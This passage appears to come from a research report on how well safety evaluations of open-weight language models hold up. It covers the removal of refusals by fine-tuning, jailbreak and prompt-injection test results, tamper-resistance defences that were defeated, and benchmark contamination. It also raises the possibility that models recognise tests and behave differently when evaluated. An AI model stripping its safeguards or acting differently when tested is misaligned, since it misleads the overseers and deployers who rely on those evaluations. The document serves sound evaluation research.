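The gap generally grows with model size. Llama 3.3 70B is an exception because the original already complied with 18% of the requests, which left fewer refusals to remove. In the Qwen family, the gap grows partly because the larger originals refuse more often. The smallest Qwen model has a negative gap because it refused little at first and the training made it worse at both tasks. Testing only the originals would suggest that Llama 405B was about as safe as the 1B version, but it was roughly twice as dangerous by this measure once the refusals were removed.

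The measure is rough, since a model that guessed at random and complied with everything would score 0.25. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that it may overestimate the danger if models answer open-ended dangerous questions less well than multiple-choice ones. Fine-tuning the 8B Llama model lowered the rated quality of its answers to harmless questions from 93% to 70%, while refusal ablation left quality almost unchanged at 92%. The fine-tuned copies of the 405B model lost their safeguards even though they ran in compressed form, but the researchers did not test an uncompressed version, so the effect of compression itself is unknown.

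TamperBench extends the finding to more models and more kinds of attack. For all 21 models, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 while largely preserving general ability. Among the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. These scores are average ratings of answers, so 0.86 does not mean that a model complied with 86% of requests. Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.64 before tampering, so its score had less room to rise than most.

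The limit on lost ability makes these scores more credible. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit, they produced a version of Qwen3-8B that complied readily but scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. Such a model might be too damaged to help with the dangerous requests it agrees to. They also ran smaller trials on two larger models. Under one type of harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, both higher than the scores of the 8B models in the same families.

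A developer's ordinary safety training did not reliably make a model harder to alter, and the differences it made were too small to protect anyone. In the Qwen3 family, models that had further training after the initial stage were somewhat less harmful after being altered than those without it. In the Llama 3 family, the models with further training were more harmful, apparently because they gave more useful answers once they complied.

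Special defences did little better. Hossain and colleagues applied seven published methods to three models each, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some defences, after careful tuning, helped against a much weaker attack in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. One called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could be useful to a company whose training data might accidentally contain some harmful text, though a determined attacker would get past it.

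### Claims that safeguards will last

Some researchers publish models whose safeguards, they claim, survive further training. Qi and colleagues, at Princeton and Google, examined two such claims. The first was about RepNoise, a method meant to remove harmful information from a model. Its developers had reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The second was about Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), the method behind the Llama 3 version whose score had changed with the chat template. Tamirisa and colleagues introduced TAR in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and claimed that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after hundreds of training steps. Qi and colleagues cite the claim as extending to 5,000 steps.

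Qi and colleagues first repeated the published attack on RepNoise with the same model, code, data and settings. They changed only the order of the training examples, which the original code had kept fixed, using a different random order in each of five runs. At two of the three training speeds, the most successful run left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one.

Randomness also undermined the evidence for TAR. Its developers had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third raised the model's score on the WMDP biology questions to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and for each attack at least one run brought the score above 60%, close to that of the original Llama model. The published figures were within the range of the new results, so the developers had not misreported anything. A deployer who repeated the test once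 could have got the same result and concluded that the safeguard worked.

The way the test results were summarised also made TAR look stronger. TAR's developers reported results against 28 attacks, but 20 of these used the same approach and training data with different settings. Their main table gave the average over all 28. An attacker can try several settings and keep whichever works, so the worst result is more informative than the average.

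Qi and colleagues also found that neither method had removed the information it was supposed to remove. Training the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored much of its tendency to answer harmful questions. Training the TAR model on biology texts whose content it was meant to retain restored much of its score on the hazardous questions. Those texts did not contain the information needed to answer these questions, so the model must have retained it.

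A later version of TAR no longer had the weakness with the chat template, but it became oversensitive to harmless biology questions. Hossain and colleagues tested a TAR model for refusals. Its worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the unprotected model's, but its MMLU-Pro score was only about 18%, compared with 45% for the unprotected model. TAR's developers had reported only a marginal benefit for refusals, so this is a less direct test of their main claim than the one by Qi and colleagues.

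Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may still have value, since some may make attacks harder or prevent accidental damage. They recommend narrower claims, similar to a rating that certifies that a household safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim for a model would specify the kinds of training, the data and the number of attempts that testers allowed. Casper and colleagues estimate that the best defences last several hundred steps under outside attack, which is closer to this form than a general statement that a model is tamper-resistant.

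### Whether capability results hold up better

Developers can reply that most of these experiments concern refusals, and that capability results are more durable because removing a refusal teaches the model nothing new. Wallace and colleagues reasoned similarly when they judged gpt-oss by what altered versions could do instead of by how often the released model refused.

The safety-gap results support this reply for models that already have the knowledge. When Dombrowski and colleagues removed safeguards from the Llama models, accuracy on the biology questions changed by no more than one percentage point, while compliance rose by 42 to 98 points. Accuracy stayed stable partly because the researchers scored the most probable answer letter even if the model would otherwise have refused. They were trying to remove refusals rather than teach biology, so the experiment does not show how much a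 model could learn from an attacker with relevant data.

TamperBench can't settle the matter because its researchers selected altered copies that had kept most of their general ability. The public derivatives tested by Han and Takahashi weren't selected this way, and they lost more than 9 points of general ability on average in both families. This contradicts the reply if it means that capability scores stay the same. But a loss of ability makes a developer's warning about dangerous capability too cautious, which is safer than a warning that understates the danger.

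A low capability score is less dependable. The protected Llama 3 model scored at guessing level on questions about biological weapons, but Qi and colleagues raised its score to above 60% by training it further, which showed that the protection had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. A developer that reports a low score after this kind of treatment is measuring the effect of another safeguard that someone can remove.

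A safety test result should stay valid longer if the model never learned the harmful material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested filtering text related to biological risks out of a model's initial training data. Casper and colleagues report that this substantially reduced the model's knowledge of the subject and used less than 1% as much computing power as the training, although the filter also discarded many harmless documents. From this and similar studies, they conclude that removing whole fields of science seems to create durable safeguards, while removing toxic text or narrower scientific topics does not. OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss had no substantial effect, so a developer's statement that it filtered its data does not show that the filtering worked. Someone can also supply the missing knowledge later by training the model further or connecting it to web search.

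The reply therefore holds up better when a developer finds that a model has dangerous knowledge than when it finds none. Most derivatives of a model with dangerous knowledge will probably have it too, but a finding of no dangerous knowledge needs a tampering test before anyone applies it to altered copies. In either case, a company that fine-tunes a model for a customer-service chatbot has to measure refusals again, because even a capability score that still holds after fine-tuning doesn't measure how often the company's copy will comply with a harmful request.

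## How repeated use wears out a safety benchmark

A company that measures refusals again often starts with a public benchmark such as HarmBench, because writing and grading hundreds of harmful requests takes time. But developers use the same benchmarks while they build their models, and the more they do so, the less a company learns from a good score. This can happen without cheating, because developers pick the version of a model that scores best, test questions end up in training data, and eventually most models score so high that chance accounts for much of the difference between them.

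### Choosing the best of several versions

Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, each of which would refuse exactly 90% of harmful requests in the long run. On a test of 400 prompts, some versions will score above 90% and others below it by luck. The standard error, the typical size of this random error, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors above 90%, or about 92.3%. The developer then releases the version with the highest score, although its true refusal rate is still 90%. With only 100 prompts, the standard error doubles and the highest score rises to more than 94% on average.

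| Equally good versions tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | Excess on 400 prompts, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.8 |

The excess is usually smaller in practice because versions of one model tend to fail on the same prompts. If the correlation between their scores is ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. A deployer cannot detect the excess by repeating the test, because the released model will score about 92.3% again on the same 400 prompts. Detecting it requires new prompts, on which the model would score about 90%.

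Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some developers test several versions privately and publish the score of only one. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model called Aya Vision. They scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The difference is within the margin of error, but a developer allowed to choose could have published the higher score. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

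The size of the advantage from testing many versions is less clear. Singh and colleagues say in one place that their simulation gives a gain of about 100 points for ten versions, and in another about 50 points for 20 versions. They acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard. The Arena measures people's preferences rather than safety, but a developer can select versions the same way using a refusal test. This is harder to detect, because a developer can run HarmBench on its own computers as often as it likes without anyone else counting the attempts.

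### What theory predicts for a reused test

Developers usually look at a model's failures, change the model and test it again, so each new version depends on earlier scores. This can inflate results much more than choosing among finished versions does. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated the problem with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Each example consisted of 10,000 random numbers and a label chosen by coin toss, so no method could predict the labels correctly more than half the time.

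The researchers divided the data into 10,000 training and 10,000 test examples. They looked for columns of numbers that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets, and combined 500 of the strongest into a prediction rule. The rule was right more than 63% of the time on the test examples but only about 50% of the time on new ones. The test result overstated the rule's accuracy because the researchers had already used the test examples to choose the columns.

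In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied how quickly such errors can grow on a competition leaderboard. The formulas below use *n* for the number of test questions and *k* for the number of submissions, and omit constant factors.

| How scores are released | How the possible error grows |
|---|---|
| Contestants fix all *k* submissions before seeing any score | √(log *k* / *n*) |
| Contestants see every score and can use it for the next submission | √(*k* / *n*) |
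| The organiser uses the Ladder | (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3) |

The second row comes from an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. A contestant submits random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps the lists that score above 50%, and then answers each question with the majority vote of those lists. On a test with 400 questions, 100 random lists are enough to reach about 60%, but the contestant would still get only 50% on other questions.

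The Ladder prevents this by giving contestants less information. It shows a new score only if the submission beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. If submissions rise from 10 to 1,000, the possible error grows tenfold on an ordinary leaderboard but only by a factor of about 1.4 under the Ladder's guarantee.

The Ladder depends on an organiser who keeps the answers secret. A public refusal test has no secret answers, since developers have the prompts and know that the right response to each is to refuse. Even with an organiser, a contestant can weaken the protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

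### Why older benchmarks held up

Real benchmarks have worn out less than the theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had used for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, then tested a wide range of existing models. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models still ranked in almost the same order.

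The newest models lost less accuracy on the new images than older ones did. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while one that had originally scored 93.5% fell to 85.2%. If reuse had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because researchers had more time to adapt them to the old images. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were probably slightly harder.

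Kaggle, a company that hosts prediction competitions, provides a cleaner check because it holds back part of the same data until a competition ends. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle as clear evidence that reuse leads to overfitting, which here means fitting a model to the quirks of a particular test. But *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports that a later study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions found little sign of overfitting. Blum and Hardt also found little in a competition with 1,785 valid submissions. They suggest that contestants effectively follow the Ladder's rule themselves when they use the leaderboard only to check whether a new model clearly beats their last one.

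*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) used 36,000 trained models to compare choosing a model's training settings on the test set with choosing them on separate data. Using the test set raised scores, but usually by less than the normal variation between training runs, and it barely changed the ranking of the models. On two image benchmarks, it made no difference in 41% and 48% of runs, nearly always because both methods picked the same settings.

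Safety benchmarks lack several features that may have protected these older tests, including a large number of test items. HarmBench has about 400 prompts, while ImageNet's standard test set has 50,000 images, so at the same error rate the random error in a HarmBench score is about 11 times as large. A developer who selects model versions by their HarmBench score is therefore more likely to choose one that scored well by chance.

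Refusal tests also usually have only two outcomes. According to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), a test with many possible answers is harder to overfit. Consistent with this, Fregonara and colleagues found that choosing settings on the test set made a difference in 87% of runs on a yes-or-no test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. That test was also much smaller than CIFAR-10, so the number of answers may not be the reason.

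Developers can train on public prompts, which raises scores far more than tuning does. Models that Fregonara and colleagues trained directly on test data scored between 98.9% and 100%.

A deployer needs to know a model's actual failure rate as well as its rank, even if safety rankings turn out to be as stable as those on ImageNet. The top ImageNet model stayed among the best three on the new images, although its accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. If a refusal rate fell by the same 11 points, from 98% to 87%, the model would answer more than six times as many harmful requests. Unlike photographs, real requests may also become less like those in the test because people who want harmful answers change their methods when a model refuses.

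### Contamination

Test prompts can enter training data by accident when people post them on websites that developers scrape. There are several ways to check for this contamination, but none is conclusive.

| Check | Who can do it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Search the training data for passages from the test | The developer, or anyone if the data is public | Misses paraphrases and translations |
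| Give the model half a question and see whether it completes it word for word | Anyone with access to the model | A model can learn from a question without being able to recite it |
| Compare the probability the model assigns to the original wording with that of a paraphrase | Anyone with the weights | The original may simply be more natural |
| Compare scores on the old test and on newly written questions | Anyone with access to the model | The new questions may be harder |

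Every model lost accuracy in the image replications, even though reuse was probably not the cause, so a lower score on new questions can be misleading by itself. A deployer should therefore test several models on the new questions. If one loses far more accuracy than others with similar original scores, contamination becomes a more plausible explanation.

Training on questions that resemble a test can also raise a model's score on it. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model with seven billion weights on different mixtures of data, of which 0%, 30% or 70% came from Chatbot Arena. They then compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions from Arena users. The copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the copy with 30% won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. The gain did not carry over to MMLU, a general knowledge test,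 on which the two copies trained on Arena data did slightly worse than the copy without it.

Some new Arena questions repeat earlier ones. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received from the site in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A test can therefore overlap with data a developer has already collected, even if users constantly add to it.

Contamination is harder to define for a refusal test. Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests, many of which naturally resemble the prompts in HarmBench. This is useful if the model also learns to refuse other requests of the same kind, but a problem if it refuses only the familiar wording.

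The best open-weight models are about 8–10 months behind the best closed ones on private capability benchmarks, whose questions are not publicly available, but only 4–6 months behind on public benchmarks. This difference suggests that familiarity with public tests raises the scores of open-weight models. The estimates rest on about 110 comparisons across eight private and nine public benchmarks. Each comparison measures the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach a given score.

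Developers of open-weight models may be training on public questions, or repeatedly adjusting their models to do well on them. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are consistent with this, because the model was further behind Opus 4.8 on a private coding test than on a public one. But the gap could have other causes. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. The private benchmarks include all the tests classed as reasoning, where open-weight models were furthest behind. Many of the public scores come from the developers, who may have used favourable settings.

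None of the 17 benchmarks measures refusals, so the size of the gap doesn't apply to safety scores. If anything, a similar comparison for safety would be more useful, because a developer can train a model to refuse a few hundred known prompts much more easily than teach it advanced mathematics.

### When a model recognises a test

A model that has never seen a benchmark's exact prompts could still recognize their style. Benchmark requests are often short, blunt and free of context, and researchers discuss them at length in papers that developers use as training data. A model might learn to treat such requests as tests and refuse them more readily than it would with an ordinary user. The benchmark would then overstate how often the model refuses in real use, and new questions written in the same style would not correct the error.

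A deployer can check whether a model recognises benchmark requests by rewriting them as messages its own users might send, with the usual spelling mistakes, background and earlier conversation. If the model complies more often with the realistic versions, it may have recognised the originals, though the added context may also have made the request seem more innocent. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a deployer can search that text for remarks about being tested. Finding none proves little, because a model may not write down everything that influences its answer.

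### Saturation

Some refusal tests are now close to saturated, at least for the leading models. In July 2026, Ubicloud published results for Claude Opus 4.8 and three open-weight models. The refusal score in the table averages results from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, a test that also rates how useful a harmful answer would be. The jailbreak score comes from JailbreakBench, a public set of attacks. The last two columns show results from new attacks that an AI system devised separately for each model.

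| Model | Refusal score | Jailbreak score | New refusal attacks that worked | New jailbreaks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 98.0 | 99.5 | 8 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.4 | 93.5 | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

HarmBench can still identify a model with weak refusals. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused only 70.5% of its prompts, while the other three models refused between 96% and 99%. StrongREJECT now seems less useful. If the refusal score weights the two tests equally, DeepSeek must have scored about 98% on StrongREJECT, about the same as the others. A developer that published only the StrongREJECT result would make DeepSeek's model look as safe as Claude.

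A small difference between high scores is more reliable when the test has more prompts. Suppose one model refuses 96% of prompts and another refuses 99%. On a test with 400 prompts, the first fails 16 times and the second four times. If the models were equally safe, chance would divide those 20 failures at least that unevenly only about 1% of the time, so the difference is probably real. With 100 prompts, the same percentages mean four failures and one. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 37% of the time, so a company would have little reason to prefer the second model.

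A perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 prompts in a test, if the prompts were independent (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Zero failures in 300 trials therefore only rules out failure rates above about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out rates above one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 prompts without a failure.

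These calculations assume that the prompts are independent. Many benchmark prompts are variations on the same request, so 300 of them may provide only as much information as a considerably smaller number of independent prompts. Grader errors also matter more when a model refuses nearly every prompt. If the grader misjudges one answer in a hundred, its error rate is as high as the failure rate of a model that refuses 99% of prompts.

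The new attacks in Ubicloud's table separated models that the public tests could not. Twelve attempts are too few to rank the models on any one kind of attack, and the difference between one success and six could be chance. The difference was much clearer over all five categories, which included prompt injection and protecting secrets. In total, 6 of 60 attacks worked on Opus and 27 of 64 worked on Kimi.

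A change in scoring explains part of the contrast with the public tests. The new attacks also counted as successful if the harmful material appeared only in the model's written reasoning, which the standard graders ignore. In response to one request about chemical synthesis, Nemotron worked through the details in its reasoning and then refused in its answer. This matters more to a company that logs the reasoning or shows it to users than to one that discards it. Safeguards around Anthropic's API may also have helped Claude, whereas the open-weight models ran with little or no added protection.

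### Safety scores that follow general ability

A safety score can also rise from one generation of models to the next without any work on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how closely safety benchmarks track general ability. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting improvements in ability as improvements in safety.

One study combined the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score per model. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results. The study then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. Safety scores are expressed so that higher always means safer behaviour.

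| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resists the jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measure general ability. The ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so by this measure TruthfulQA is as much a capability test as they are. More capable models may really be more truthful, which benefits users whatever the cause. But a developer cannot cite a higher TruthfulQA score as evidence that it did more for safety, since training a larger model could have produced the same result.

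The finding does not apply to jailbreak tests. More capable models did slightly worse on HarmBench with all three kinds of jailbreak in the study, so general progress does not explain today's high scores on such tests. Better safety training, contamination or selection might explain them. The study's models date from 2024 or earlier, and the relationship may have changed since.

The result sometimes depends on which part of a benchmark a developer reports. BBQ tests for social bias with short stories about two people, such as a story about a crime. In one version the story doesn't reveal who did it, and an unbiased model should answer that it can't tell. In the other the story gives the answer, so it mainly tests reading comprehension. Scores on the first version correlated with capability at −0.37, and scores on the second at 0.77. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for using the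 second as a safety measure. A deployer who finds a BBQ score in a model card should check which version it refers to.

Deployers who fine-tune a model can partly avoid the problem by running the same benchmark on the original and the fine-tuned copy, because the two are usually much closer in ability than models from different developers. They should also measure general ability, which fine-tuning often reduces. If the fine-tuned copy scores lower on TruthfulQA, it may have become less truthful, or it may only have lost some factual knowledge.

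## What many releases and derivatives do to overall assurance

Even a benchmark that no developer has trained on will miss some dangerous models. As developers release more models, these misses add up, and it becomes less likely that every model that passed is safe. A pass remains just as informative about each individual model, provided the test stays equally good.

### One pass and many passes

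Suppose that a share *p* of releases is dangerous and that testing misses a dangerous model with probability β. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous model passes among *N* releases is

1 − (1 − *p*β)^*N*

Suppose that 2% of models are dangerous (*p* = 2%), and that the test passes 10% of dangerous models (β = 10%) and every safe one. A model that passes then has only a 0.2% chance of being dangerous, so a company choosing one model has good reason to value the pass. A government that wants no dangerous model released faces a higher risk, because it has to count every release. Among 37 releases, the number of model families that Paskov and colleagues reviewed, the chance that at least one dangerous model passes is about 7%. Among 500, the number of models in the survey by Chae and colleagues, it is 63%. On average, ten of those 500 models would be dangerous,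 and testing would catch nine of them.

These values of *p* and β are invented, so the results show how the risk grows but don't estimate its size. The table gives results for other values.

| Case | *p* | β | Chance that a model that passed is dangerous | At least one miss in 37 releases | At least one miss in 500 releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 2% | 10% | 0.2% | 7% | 63% |
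| Worn-out test | 2% | 30% | 0.6% | 20% | 95% |
| More capable models | 10% | 10% | 1.1% | 31% | 99% |
| Much better test | 2% | 0.74% | 0.015% | 0.5% | 7% |

A single pass does become weaker evidence of safety if contamination makes the test less reliable, or if more of the models are dangerous to begin with. The last row shows how much better a test must be to keep the overall risk at 7% when releases grow from 37 to 500. It would be hard to prove that a test is that good. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 0.74% of dangerous models, testers would have to run it on about 400 models known to be dangerous and detect every one.

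The share of dangerous models is likely to rise as open-weight models become more capable. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, and are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In October 2026, the institute reported that GLM-5.3 had used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Meta's OPT models from 2022 probably could not do this, however much they were fine-tuned.

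A single value of *p* for all releases is therefore too simple. Suppose that 37 leading models each have a 10% chance of being dangerous and 463 less capable ones each have a 0.1% chance, with β still at 10%. The chance of at least one miss is then about 34%, and it would be 31% for the 37 leading models alone. For severe harms, CAISI and other testers are right to concentrate on the most capable releases.

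### When developers share a faulty test

The formula also assumes that a miss on one model doesn't make a miss on the next more likely. That is doubtful, because many developers use the same benchmarks and similar AI graders. For example, if a popular test includes no long conversations, every model whose refusals fail only after several turns will pass it.

In the extreme case, the shared test has a 10% chance of missing every dangerous model and a 90% chance of catching them all. With *p* at 2%, the chance that at least one dangerous model passes among 500 falls from 63% to 10%. The average number of misses is still one, because failures are rarer but each lets through about ten dangerous models at once.

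A long run of passes on a shared test can be evidence that the test is blind. If 37 models in a row pass, the probability that the test is blind rises from 10% to about 19%, because a working test would have had a 53% chance of failing at least one of them. After 500 straight passes, the probability is above 99.9%. These figures assume that *p* is 2%. If dangerous models are much rarer, a working test would also produce an unbroken run of passes. Testers can check directly by fine-tuning a model to be dangerous and seeing whether their test catches it.

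A second test helps most if it fails for different reasons than the first. If two tests each miss 10% of dangerous models independently, both will miss 1%, which lowers the chance of missing at least one dangerous model among 500 releases from 63% to about 10%. But if half of each test's misses come from an AI grader that both tests use, both will miss about 5%, and the chance falls only to 41%.

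Models derived from the same original can inherit the same fault, even if their makers use different tests. If Alibaba overlooked a weakness in a Qwen model, thousands of models built from it may have the same weakness.

### Comparisons with a moving baseline

A comparative safety argument, like the one Meta made for Code World Model, is persuasive for a single release. Anyone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can already download the best one available, so releasing another of equal ability adds little risk, while withholding it would deprive legitimate users.

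The argument that a new model adds little risk beyond existing ones gets weaker over a series of releases. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 30% on a test of some dangerous skill, and developers treat a lead of up to three points as negligible. The first developer releases a model that scores 33%, which becomes the new baseline. The second releases one that scores 36%. If this continues for ten releases, the best open-weight model scores 60%, double the original score, although every developer has truthfully reported an increase of only three points.

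In practice, baselines change as new models are released. OpenAI added Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking to its comparison for gpt-oss partway through, and Meta then included gpt-oss in its own comparison. Margins did not accumulate in Meta's case because its model never had the highest score, but a developer with a slightly stronger model could have made the same argument.

Statistical noise can make the margins larger than developers intend. Meta and OpenAI both used a set of 101 virology questions. If two models score around 50% on a test of that length and their errors are independent, a difference of less than about 14 points is not statistically significant. The threshold is lower if both models tend to fail the same questions. A developer that treats "not significantly better" as "no better" can therefore present a larger increase as negligible by using a shorter test.

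Comparing models one skill at a time can also hide an increase in combined capability. A new model might match the best open-weight model in biology and a different one in using software tools without exceeding either. It would still be the first open-weight model that strong in both.

Developers could address this by comparing each release with a fixed baseline, the best open-weight models as of an agreed date, as well as with the best ones available now. In the example above, the tenth developer would report a lead of three points over the current best model and 30 points over the fixed baseline. Open weights make this practical, because testers can rerun the old models years later with new questions and better tools.

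A fixed baseline shows the accumulated increase, but developers still have to decide how to respond to it. By the tenth release, other models are already 27 points above the baseline, so withholding the new one would avoid only the last three. Developers would need to agree in advance on a score at which they would withhold a model, whatever others have released. Other developers cannot adopt OpenAI's thresholds, because OpenAI has not published them. Withholding a model also has little effect if the developer's competitors keep releasing theirs.

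### How many models there are

Hugging Face (2026) reports that its site grew to more than two million public models in 2025. According to AI World (2025), the first million took over 1,000 days from the start of tracking in March 2022, and the second took 335 days. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, reports 2.43 million models in January 2026 and 2.96 million in August, an increase of more than 2,000 a day.

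Many of these models process images or speech, and few people use most of them. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied downloads from June 2020 to August 2025, counting each user at most once a day per model. Of 1.88 million models, the 851,000 with at least 200 downloads accounted for 97.6% of all downloads, and 2,875 popular models accounted for almost half.

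Estimates of the number of derivatives vary widely. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for its Qwen models, according to Fortune (2026). In an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counts 151,448 on its own site, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. Alibaba may be including models on other sites or models whose makers did not name Qwen as the source. A separate Hugging Face table has a lower total for Qwen but divides the derivatives by type. The table below shows four of the organisations in it.

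| Original developer | Models with derivatives | Derivatives | Adapters | Fine-tuned models | Compressed copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 271 | 134,553 | 94,320 | 28,908 | 9,564 |
| Google | 350 | 74,703 | 38,865 | 32,433 | 3,187 |
| Meta (main account) | 72 | 38,818 | 13,225 | 21,056 | 3,597 |
| OpenAI | 30 | 16,596 | 3,592 | 12,304 | 672 |

An adapter is a small file of extra weights trained to run on top of the original model. It changes the model's behaviour much as ordinary fine-tuning does, but it is easier to make and share, which may explain why adapters make up 70% of the Qwen derivatives. On average, each Qwen model in the table has about 500 derivatives.

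The formula for missed models is of little use for refusals in derivatives, because derivatives without refusals are already known to exist. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. For severe misuse, it makes more sense to count an original model as dangerous if any of its altered copies would be. A deployer, however, is concerned with whether the particular copy it uses has lost its refusals.

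### How documentation gets lost

Intermediaries publish some of the most popular copies of open-weight models. Longpre and colleagues describe them as a new layer that compresses, fine-tunes or repackages other developers' models. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the community account lmstudio-community had 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account and 4.6% for Qwen's. Another such account, Unsloth, is the third-largest source of derivatives, according to Hugging Face's August report. A company that fine-tunes an Unsloth copy of a Qwen model is two steps removed from the version Alibaba tested.

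Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million models from Hugging Face and linked derivatives to the parent models they were made from. One family, built on IBM's Granite 3.1, had 147 members over five generations. About 67% of the models had a model card. Models with known relatives were more likely to have one, so derivatives usually had some documentation, but the parent's card was on average about twice as long as the derivative's. About 30% of derivatives had cards with wording that marks automatically generated text.

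A shorter card can be just as good. A compressed copy, for example, may need only a link to the original card and a description of the compression. But automatically generated text usually comes from the training software, which cannot determine whether anyone has tested the derivative's refusals.

Licence terms also get lost. Laufer and colleagues found that the licence changed in about 15% of 320,065 links between a parent model and a derivative, usually towards fewer restrictions. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who shares a derivative to pass on its terms, which forbid certain uses. When derivatives of Gemma models had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains those terms. A deployer who reads only the derivative's licence may not learn about the restrictions, or that the model came from Google.

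Safety information is even scarcer. Han and Takahashi collected 6,173 fine-tuned models and adapters made from six original models. They discarded model cards without relevant keywords and had an AI model read the rest.

| What the card documents | Derivatives | Share of 6,173 |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | 3,250 | 52.6% |
| Training dataset | 1,234 | 20.0% |
| Safety-related intent or measures | 483 | 7.8% |

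The share that report their own safety test results is probably much lower than 7.8%, because that figure counts any statement of safety-related intent. Even a card announcing the removal of refusals counts as having a safety note in the researchers' list of models they later tested. The AI model may also have misread some cards. Han and Takahashi warn that safety notes poorly predict how a derivative behaves. Vikhr-Instruct's card has no safety note, yet the model resisted harmful requests better than Meta's original.

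Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that a developer's evaluation does not transfer to derivatives and that the mismatch widens with each generation. The fine-tuning experiments described earlier support the first claim for refusals, but less so for dangerous knowledge. Toh and Jain offer no measurements for the second claim. It is plausible because each change can weaken refusals further, but a later fine-tune can also restore them. Documentation does get thinner with each generation, so a deployer using a third-generation derivative often cannot tell whether its refusals have been weakened or restored.

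### Why platforms cannot test everything

Hugging Face could in principle test each model when someone uploads it. The 15 benchmarks that Han and Takahashi used contain 12,538 prompts. Running them on 2,000 new models a day would produce about 25 million answers daily. Han and Takahashi graded each answer with three AI judges, which at this scale would take about 75 million judgments a day. The largest models each need several expensive processors to run, and image and speech models need different tests.

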